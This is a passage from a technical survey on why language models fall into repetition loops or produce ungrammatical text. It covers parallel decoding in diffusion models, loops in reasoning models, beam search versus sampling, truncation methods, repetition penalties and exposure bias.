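| DAWN (separates strongly dependent positions) | 79.6% | 4.5 |
| Zoabi and colleagues' rule | 80.7% | 5.0 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, their rule was on average 5.1 times as fast as the lowest-entropy rule, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Most of that speed does not come from the interaction term. Removing the term in a test with Dream increased speed from 49 to 56 tokens per second and lowered accuracy only from 73.2% to 72.4%.

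The term also targets only one kind of error. Masks that both predict "get" have similar distributions, so the rule tends not to fill them together. The masks for "Harry Wars" share almost no candidate words, so they would incur little penalty even though the two words depend completely on each other. Zoabi and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is only a proxy for the risk of filling two masks together.

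### Feeding back soft predictions

A mask normally carries no information from one step to the next. If the network gave "Harry" a probability of 0.6 but the program did not fill that mask, the next step starts again from the same mask. Soft-token methods instead blend the mask with the most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This is possible because the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and these lists can be averaged. The next prediction at each position can then take account of the likely words at the others.

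Earlier versions, including Soft-Masking, EvoToken-DLM and DMax, train the network to take these blends as input. Kawamura and colleagues used them without training. A plain average of the mask and the candidate tokens can have an unusually small magnitude, so they adjusted its direction gradually and kept its magnitude equal to the mask's. Their method changes only the network's input at the unfilled positions, leaving the network itself and the rule for choosing masks unchanged.

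With soft predictions, LLaDA-2.0 mini's GSM8K scores at two, four and eight tokens per step rose to 90.6%, 87.4% and 54.2%. Dream gained more on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Tokens per step | Standard | With soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.7% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 14.0% |

The original LLaDA's GSM8K score at eight tokens per step did not improve from 36.8%. Even with soft predictions, the program chooses the tokens within a step independently. The feedback helps by shifting the probabilities towards compatible words before that choice, as when it made "Harry Potter" the most probable answer.

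### Adding a model of the joint choice

Other methods remove some of the independence itself. They require training, but only of an added component, while the diffusion model stays fixed.

Li and colleagues' method, CoDD, multiplies the diffusion model's predictions by those of a small model that assigns probabilities to whole combinations of tokens. They used a hidden Markov model, which links neighboring tokens through a chain of unobserved states. After "He is from", choosing each token independently can produce "San York", but the small model can give that pair a low probability and "San Diego" a high one. Training the small model took about three hours on a graphics processor, and using it added about 4% to 5% to Dream's running time.

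The gains on GSM8K were largest when Dream wrote in the fewest steps:

| Steps per answer | Dream | Dream with CoDD |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| 128 | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| 64 | 34.0% | 56.4% |

LLaDA benefited less. At 64 steps, CoDD raised its score from 32.4% to 34.7% with the usual confidence rule.

In CoDiLA, a method from Hersche and colleagues, a small left-to-right model chooses the final words. The large diffusion model predicts probabilities for a block of two to eight tokens, and the small model uses these probabilities to generate the block one token at a time. The chain rule therefore applies within the block, but the diffusion model still runs only once per block. Hersche and colleagues trained the small model with cross-entropy to recover the original tokens.

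On HumanEval, the share of outputs in which a test program could find no usable code fell from 18% to 4% for blocks of two tokens, from 38% to 13% for blocks of four, and from 70% to 16% for blocks of eight. The small model's programming ability does not seem to explain the improvement, since versions with three to seven times as many parameters did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Repetition that joint modeling does not remove

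Li and colleagues also had Dream continue passages from Wikipedia. They measured the share of repeated four-token runs and the text's perplexity according to a separate language model:

| Steps | Repeated runs, Dream | Repeated runs, with CoDD | Perplexity, Dream | Perplexity, with CoDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.401 | 0.427 | 4.66 | 4.15 |
| 32 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 4.67 | 4.08 |
| 16 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 3.32 | 2.92 |

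Dream repeated itself more when it wrote in fewer steps, and CoDD slightly increased the repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the lower perplexity that Li and colleagues treat as a sign of better text can also accompany worse writing. Dream's perplexity was lowest at 16 steps, where the model repeated itself most.

Zhong and colleagues found that some outputs of the 100-billion-parameter model repeated until they filled the available space of about 32,000 tokens. In these outputs, the model wrote five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual. The speed is probably more a result of the loop than its cause, because when the model is almost certain of the next repetition, its tokens pass any confidence test. Left-to-right models also get into such loops, even though they never fill two positions at once.

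## Why left-to-right models fall back on an easy repeated step

A left-to-right model can represent any distribution over sentences, so it avoids the parallel models' problem of choosing words independently. If all its probabilities were right, sampling would produce loops only as often as they appear in the training text. But real models learn imperfectly, and hedging can then lead to a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied this in reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer.

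### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens, with no penalty on repeated words. With greedy decoding, these shares of responses looped:

| Models | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
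|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (1.5 and 7 billion) and its teacher, QwQ (32 billion) | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions written by a teacher model, QwQ. The smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in only 4%, so copying alone can't explain the student's loops. Pipis and colleagues attribute them to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learned.

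The strict definition of a loop helps exclude harmless repetition. Requiring only ten tokens to appear ten times raised QwQ's looping rate to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases inspected were harmless, such as an expression that recurs throughout a calculation.

Difficulty matters as well as size. Most models looped far more on the five problems they solved least often than on the five they solved most often. The exceptions were Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems.

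### A hard step beside an easy one

At many points in a solution, a writer can either take a step that makes progress or do something easier, such as restating the problem. Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result about a learner that can't tell which hard step is right.

Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each calls for a different hard step. In every situation, the training text takes the right hard step with probability 1 − p and the same easy step with probability p. A learner that can't distinguish the situations must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Its average cross-entropy loss in situation i is

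−p ln q₀ − (1 − p) ln qᵢ

and its average over all n situations is

−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

This is the same loss the learner would have if the steps in the text were drawn at random, with probability p for the easy step and (1 − p)/n for each hard one. Because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, the learner minimizes this loss only by assigning those same probabilities.

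With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the model gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among the five hard steps, so each gets 0.14. In the training text, the right hard step comes next 70% of the time, but greedy decoding picks the easy step because it is the most probable single option. If that step only restates something, the model is back where it was, and greedy decoding picks the easy step again.

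The easy step, which has probability p, is the most likely choice whenever the number of indistinguishable hard steps, n, is greater than (1 − p)/p. If the text takes the easy step 30% of the time, three hard steps are enough, but if it does so only 10% of the time, ten are needed. This may explain why some ordinary chat models hardly loop while reasoning models from the same families do. Reasoning models' solutions contain many more restatements and returns to earlier points.

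In real text, a step is usually several tokens long. The result still applies because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### The star-graph experiment

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle in which they could control both kinds of step. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths, each four steps long, branch from the root. The model receives a list of the connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write a walk from start to goal. At each node, the training walks move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

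Jumping back to the start node is easy to learn because the prompt names it. Following a path is also easy, since each node has only one way forward. The model has to choose only at the root, which has five connections, and the right choice depends on which path ends at the goal.

Pipis and colleagues trained a network with about 85 million parameters on two million examples, using cross-entropy. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. Its walks often alternated between the start and the root, and many ran out of space. When the paths were only two steps long, the network learned to choose correctly at the root, with near-perfect accuracy and no loops under greedy decoding.

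Smaller networks looped again, even when the paths were short. In a version with more node labels, the original twelve-layer network never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer network returned 10.35 times per walk on average, and a one-layer network 52.96 times. The small networks also overestimated the probability of this return, which was actually 0.3, averaging 0.36 with two layers and 0.53 with one. The proof does not predict this overestimate. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks favor actions that are common and simple.

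The figures for these small networks come from a corrected version of the study, published in October 2026. An error had left padding, the filler that makes sequences the same length, visible to the networks during training. Pipis and colleagues retrained them and reached the same main conclusions. The error did not affect the tests of existing reasoning models.

### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

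Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walk chooses one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if it has not found the goal. At the start, the network only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2, and its errors were around 0.05.

Greedy decoding turns these small errors into loops if the same path keeps scoring slightly higher than the others. The top-ranked path was the same on two consecutive visits to the root 80.46% of the time, compared with about 20% if the errors changed at random between visits. The network took its most frequent path 11.84 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44.43% of tests.

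The network's tendency to stay on the same path must come at least partly from the probabilities it learned, not only from the effect of its earlier choices. The second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60.29% of cases, even though greedy decoding does not take it.

A small change to the training walks removed the loops. Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of every path already tried by 0.1 after a walk's first visit to the root, and divided the difference among the untried paths. A network trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. The researchers suggest that developers could similarly make a teacher's written solutions favor new approaches whenever the solutions return to an earlier decision.

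Hard choices and persistent errors can also combine. In a version with ten paths, the training walk takes the correct path with probability 0.5, each of four particular wrong paths with probability 0.125, and never the other five. If the network can't tell which path is correct, it can still identify a wrong path as one of the four once the walk has taken it and returned. That path then has probability 0.125, while the other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path that just failed is now the most probable. In the experiment, the greedy network succeeded in 15.0% of tests and took its most frequent path 16.89 times on average.

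### What a higher temperature can repair

Developers commonly reduce loops by raising the temperature. For example, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 model, partly to prevent endless repetition.

The earlier example of one easy and five hard steps shows how this works. If the learner's probabilities do not change between attempts, temperature has these effects:

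| Temperature | Probability of the easy step | Probability of the right hard step | Average attempts until it takes any hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 409 |

At temperature 1, the learner soon leaves the loop, but it takes the right step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training text. Even an extremely high temperature could raise this only to one in six, because it would make all six steps equally likely.

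The puzzle gave a similar result. Pipis and colleagues trained a network on walks that sometimes tried a wrong path, so that it could learn to explore. At temperature 1, its responses averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit in about 72% of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it.

Temperature worked much better when the network had only small, persistent errors. In the version with five equally likely paths, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the responses were almost as long as a perfect learner's (29.56 against 29.92). Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable remedy for small learning errors but only a stopgap for large ones.

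A high temperature can also lower the quality of answers. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (Liquid AI, 2026) describes training two models to prefer other tokens at the exact point where a loop begins. Before this training, one of the models scored better on benchmarks as the temperature rose and its loops became rarer. Afterward, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding and worse at temperature 1. Much of the apparent benefit of randomness had therefore come from avoiding loops.

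### From the puzzle to real solutions

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same mechanisms in two solutions by the smaller OpenThinker3 model. One problem asks about twelve letters that form six random pairs, each written in alphabetical order. The model kept restating that a word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text where the final loop began and had this student model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight.

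In the other problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student repeatedly derived the same contradiction. From that point, the student corrected the mistake in 19 of 50 continuations, and the teacher corrected it in all 50. The student later began to repeat a short list of sums, and the teacher looped too when it continued greedily from there. The teacher may have looped because it was continuing the student's confused text, or because of its own learning errors.

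These examples are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. In the puzzle, each step is a single token, so researchers can compare the learned probabilities with the correct ones. In ordinary text, many different sentences can express the same step, so p and n are very hard to measure. The tests show that the teacher was more likely to make progress, but not that the student divided its probability among steps it couldn't tell apart. There may also be other causes, including the model's growing confidence once a loop has begun. The Phi-4 loops fit the theory poorly, since they often start after the model has already solved the problem.

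Liquid AI also believes that models fall back on familiar phrases when they are uncertain. In an early version of one of its models, the words that most often began a loop included "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait", which often introduce a second attempt at a problem. But the most common was "the", which began 11% of loops, and that may be only because it is a frequent word.

### Does size or reinforcement learning prevent loops?

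Larger models also looped less in *Jais 3* (2026), a later report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic and trained on nearly the same data. The report measured loops after the models had learned from example conversations. Averaged over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the rate was 31.1% at 0.9 billion parameters, 14.1% at 7 billion and 5.4% at 375 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models, but it defined a loop as a return to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong.

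Larger models still loop on some tasks. Lazaridis and colleagues found substantial looping in Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters on three prompts chosen because they tend to cause loops. Raising the response limit from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens neither increased the looping nor stopped it.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, obtained less consistent results with LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts that demand long calculations or many steps of reasoning. They counted repeated sentences and repeated digits separately. These are the rates at temperature 0.1:

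| Models and type of loop | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, sentences | 61.4% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, digits | 30.6% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3, sentences | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, digits | 25.3% | 29.6% | 33.4% |

In both families, the smallest model repeated sentences most often. Only digit loops became more common with model size, and only in Qwen3. Those counts are also less reliable, because the test could count a correct answer as a loop. For example, one sample prompt requires 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct decimals are all zeros. Duan and colleagues also used a mild penalty on repeated tokens, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of Pipis and colleagues.

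These results support the idea that reasoning models loop because their training text contains so many restatements. Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters repeated sentences in less than 2% of responses, but repeated digits in about half. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced sentence loops more than digit loops. For the smallest distilled model in the table, sentence loops fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, while digit loops fell only from 30.6% to 14.9%.

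The effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, is less clear. QwQ, which was trained this way, loops much less than the models trained to imitate it, but it is also much larger. Phi-4 allows a closer comparison because one version was trained to imitate another model's solutions and a second also received some reinforcement learning. The two versions looped at almost the same rate in Pipis and colleagues' test, 43% and 45%. Pipis and colleagues compare reinforcement learning to imitating the best of several of the model's own attempts. Those attempts can still contain steps that are hard for the model to learn, so the same mechanism could apply.

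Reinforcement learning can remove loops when developers design it to do so. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports the loop rate of a small reasoning model at each stage of training. Training on example solutions lowered the rate only slightly, from 15.74% to 14.98%. It fell to 4.32% after the company trained the model to prefer other responses to looping ones, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning that included a penalty for repeated phrases. In *Jais 3*, separate training against loops reduced the average rate from 13.8% to 1.2%, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code then halved it to 0.6%.

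## Why the most probable text repeats and a random sample can be ungrammatical

Many of the loops in reasoning models appeared under greedy decoding and became rarer at higher temperatures. The text a model produces therefore depends on both its word probabilities and how the decoding program chooses from them. Choosing the most probable words tends to cause repetition, while drawing words at random produces some that don't fit.

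### The most probable sequence is rarely typical

Suppose a source produces the letter "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4, independently at each step, and a model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The most probable string of ten letters is ten a's, because replacing any "a" with a "b" lowers the probability. But the probability of ten a's is only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Each string of six a's and four b's is less likely, at 0.12%, but there are 210 such strings, and together they make up 25% of the source's output. About two thirds of the ten-letter strings it produces contain five, six or seven a's.

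Greedy decoding and beam search both return ten a's, so a perfect model produces a string that its source would generate about once in 165 attempts. For 100 letters, the chance that the source generates a string with no "b" is less than one in 10²².

Text of this kind is also too predictable. The ten a's have a perplexity of 1.67, compared with about 1.96 for the source's strings. Perplexity can therefore show when decoding has moved away from typical text.

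### Beam search and sampling with GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed how large this effect is in real text, using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters. One prompt described scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, keeping 32 partial texts, began a sentence about a study from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. Pure sampling, which draws from the full distribution, wrote that the animals "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

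For the main experiment, they generated 5,000 passages with each method. Each passage continued the opening of a web page and could be up to 200 tokens long. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The perplexities below are those of the generated text, as measured by GPT-2 itself:

| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
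| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text, given the model's probability for each text and people's ratings of how typical it seems. Higher scores are better. Twenty people rated each of 200 passages per method. Nucleus sampling scored highest, but top-k sampling with a large k came close. Both scores are somewhat indirect because Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before measuring. They did this because truncation gives most tokens a probability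 of zero, which pushed HUSE close to zero.

GPT-2 gave human text a much lower probability per token than it gave the beam search output, so a better search for high-probability text would not have led to text like a human's. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained word by word are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Part of the effect needs no such explanation, since it appears even in the example of random a's and b's.

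### When exact search returns nothing

In translation, the most probable output is often no text at all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. Each added token can only lower a text's total probability, so a program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. They applied this to 2,169 English sentences and a left-to-right model that translates into German:

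| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable output. An empty translation consists only of the end token, so its probability is that of one token. The probability of a longer translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 40 tokens at 0.7 each give about six in ten million. If the end token has a probability of one in 100,000 at the start, the empty translation is about 16 times as likely. Exact search, which does find the most probable output, almost always returned the empty translation for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

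Stahlberg and Byrne regard this as a serious error in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead attribute much of the problem to searching for the most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. These samples generally resembled human translations more closely in length and word use than beam search outputs did. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair, 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had an average of 1.2.

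A single random translation was still worse than one from beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore tested minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several translations (30 in their test) and returns the one most similar to the others. An empty translation can't win, because it resembles none of them. On METEOR, another score based on similarity to a reference, the test results were:

| Languages | Beam search | One random sample | Most similar of 30 |
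|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, both directions | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, both directions | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 |

The new method did better where training data were scarce, but not for German. These results support the claim that the models had learned more than their most probable outputs suggest, although they don't show that training was free of error.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and a fraction e of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − e)/20 and each bad output e/10, so the most probable output is good as long as e is below one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ good answers. A bad output then becomes the most probable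 once e exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, although random sampling would almost never produce it.

This explains why the problem is worse for longer sentences. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, but too slowly to offset the growing number of good translations. When they fixed the output length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search restricted to the reference's length scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search, on the part of their test set where this restricted search was feasible. The most probable text of a given length can therefore be good when the source determines most of its content.

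### Why training leaves a tail of wrong words

Pure sampling fails for a different reason. Let p(w) be the true probability of word w in some context and q(w) the model's. The average cross-entropy loss is the entropy of p, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p‖q) = sum over all words w of p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)]

Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing this divergence. It weights each word by its true probability, so a word that never occurs contributes nothing directly, however much probability the model gives it. The only cost is indirect, because the real words have less probability left to share. If a model puts 1% on impossible words and divides the other 99% correctly, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. But if it gives zero to a word that occurs 1% of the time, the divergence is infinite. Swapping p and q reverses these costs:

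| Error | D(p‖q), minimized in training | D(q‖p), its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probability on words that never occur | 0.01 | infinite |
| No probability on a word that occurs 1% of the time | infinite | 0.01 |

Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but the imbalance remains. Giving the real word a probability of one in a million, with the other words in their correct proportions, adds 0.08 nats to the loss, eight times as much as putting 1% on impossible words. The loss is lowest when there are no errors, but a model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible gets a lower loss by leaving a little probability on all of them.

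*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the wrong words have a combined probability of 1% at every step, 87% of 200-token samples will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Reducing that probability to 0.1% would cut the share to 18%, which readers would notice, but it would lower the loss by only 0.009 nats per token.

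GPT-2 seems to give too much total probability to unlikely words. If a model's probabilities were right, its random samples would have about the same perplexity as human text. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2's random samples had a perplexity of 22.73, while human text had a perplexity of 12.38.

A wrong word also damages what comes after it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a much simpler model, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of four words and gives a little probability to all other words. Once it drew a word that did not fit, the four-word sequence containing that word had never occurred in its training text, so it had only the added probabilities to draw from and produced nonsense.

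### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sets the probability of unlikely words to zero before sampling and scales up the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of words in every context, even though the number of suitable words varies. With k at 40, it discards good words when hundreds would fit and keeps bad ones when only two or three would.

Nucleus sampling adapts the number of allowed words to the context. With p at 0.95, GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand words after "The" at the start of a text, but after "Donald" it allows only "Trump", whose probability of 0.96 exceeds p by itself. Nucleus sampling can therefore exclude a word with a probability of nearly 5%, which is far higher than that of a typical word in the tail.

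Hewitt and colleagues propose two rules that look at each word's own probability. Epsilon sampling keeps every word above a fixed threshold, such as 0.0003. This works after "Donald" but removes too many words after "The", where thousands of good words each have a very low probability. Eta sampling lowers the threshold in such contexts:

threshold = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h))

Here h is the entropy of the model's distribution in nats. With ε at 0.0009, the threshold starts to fall once h reaches the entropy of a choice among 33 equally likely words.

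In a comparison of long texts from GPT-2 Large, human judges preferred eta sampling in 53% of cases and nucleus sampling in 40%. Eta sampling was also better at leaving a loop. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. They then measured how often the model continued the repetition:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
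|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 47% | 27% |
| Epsilon sampling | 23% | 11% |
| Eta sampling | 26% | 12% |

Nucleus sampling probably did worse because it keeps only the repeated word once that word's probability exceeds p. A rule that removes wrong words can therefore also remove the words that would end the repetition.

Truncation also helps when the program searches for the most probable text. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, kept only the nucleus at each step of an English–French translation and then searched what remained almost exhaustively. This scored 40.6 BLEU with p at 0.6, about the same as ordinary beam search at its best (40.8), but only 27.8 with p at 0.9. Ordinary beam search fell to 11.8 when it kept 320 partial texts. An end token at the start of a translation is normally outside the nucleus, so truncation removes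 the empty translation from the search.

### What truncation can guarantee

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that truncation can remove every impossible word if the model's errors are small enough. If the model never underestimates the logarithm of a word's true probability p(w) by more than δ, then the probability it assigns, q(w), is at least exp(−δ) × p(w). When word i is impossible, the true probabilities of the other words add up to 1, so the model gives them at least exp(−δ) in total and word i at most 1 − exp(−δ). Any threshold at or above this value therefore discards all impossible words.

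For a threshold of 0.001 to provide this guarantee, the model must give every word at least 99.9% of its true probability. If the model can give a word as little as half its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.5, which leaves at most one word in nearly every context. The theorem explains why removing improbable words is sensible, but it does not justify the thresholds that developers use. Even a word that is possible in its context can be a poor choice.

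No probability threshold can exclude a wrong word and keep a right one when the wrong word has the higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these errors to the network's last layer. GPT-2 computes the scores for its roughly 50,000 tokens from about a thousand numbers, so it can't set every probability independently. They used this structure to identify some words that must be possible despite a low probability. Human judges only narrowly preferred the resulting text (43% to 38% at one setting, and 48% to 47% at a stricter one), and the extra calculation took about a tenth of a second per token.

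### Penalties and current settings

A decoding program can also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token used at least once. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier use. A third kind, usually called a repetition penalty, divides positive scores by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it, so a constant of 1 has no effect.

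A presence penalty of 1.5 multiplies a used token's odds against unused ones by exp(−1.5), or 0.22. Suppose each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.99 and all the alternatives are unused. The penalty lowers that probability to 0.957, which raises the chance that sampling leaves the loop during one round from 10% to 36%. Greedy decoding stays in the loop because the repeated token still ranks first.

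These penalties discourage necessary repetition, such as a person's name, a comma or a variable in a program, as well as loops. *Correct model card*, the revised documentation of a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3, recommends a presence penalty between 0 and 2 against endless repetition. It also warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

Recommendations for 2026 models differ. According to Tabbit's *Qwen 3.8 + SillyTavern*, a guide to settings for a chat program, Qwen recommends these values for Qwen 3.8:

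| Setting | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Top-k | 20 | 20 |
| Presence penalty | 0 | 1.5 |

Other companies no longer let users choose these settings. In 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a user sets. Google's document *Gemini 3.6 Flash* adds that custom presence and frequency penalties produce an error. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 rejects non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k. Both companies may still use truncation or penalties internally.

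### Do decoding fixes leave the cause in place?

Changing the decoding method does not change the model's probabilities, so it cannot remove the cause of bad text if those probabilities are at fault. Pure sampling at temperature 1 is a useful test of whether they are, because it draws from the model's distribution without altering it.

Pure sampling from GPT-2 made repetitive passages slightly rarer than in human text, without any further training, so always taking the top-ranked word was a necessary part of the cause of repetition. However, GPT-2 still produces wrong words when sampled, and its samples are much less predictable than human text. Truncation hides this problem without fixing it. Nucleus sampling, for example, brings the perplexity close to that of human text, but only by discarding rare correct words along with the wrong ones.

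Some reasoning models loop even when their output is sampled, which suggests that the cause is the probabilities themselves. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, one user reported trying every possible setting on Qwen3.6 without stopping its repetition in long contexts. This is weak evidence, because the user's last attempt combined a mild repetition penalty with a temperature of 0.4, and a temperature that low may itself encourage loops.

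Further training can change the most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta. It was empty for 16% of prompts with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had trained further on complete answers. But for another 4.6% of prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder meaning "no output".

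## How a model's own output leads it into a loop

A common explanation for bad text is exposure bias: the model is trained to continue reference text, but during generation it has to continue its own output. That output can affect what follows in opposite ways. Randomly sampled text tends to become less predictable as it grows longer, while text that has started to repeat becomes more predictable with each repetition.

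### How errors can compound

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) gave an early account of how a wrong token can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in language models that plan a sequence of software tools, where one tool may need another's output. A wrong choice early in the plan can lead to more wrong choices, because the model bases them on a plan that is already faulty.

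Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, bound this effect using a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the context is human text, and T the length of the output. The total error then lies between Tε, if mistakes do not affect later tokens, and T²ε, in the worst case.

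Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token. If mistakes have no effect on later tokens, a text of 100 tokens contains 0.1 errors on average. If the first mistake makes every later token wrong, the average is 4.9. For a text of 200 tokens, that average rises to 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors.

### Sampled text becomes less predictable

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) tested for this drift by measuring the entropy of a model's next-word distribution as it generated text. A perfect model's output would be statistically identical to human text, so its average entropy should stay level. In the models tested, it rose as the text got longer. GPT-2's entropy, expressed on the same scale as perplexity, was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 in its own long outputs. Three other models showed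 smaller relative increases, one of them from 28.1 to 34.7.

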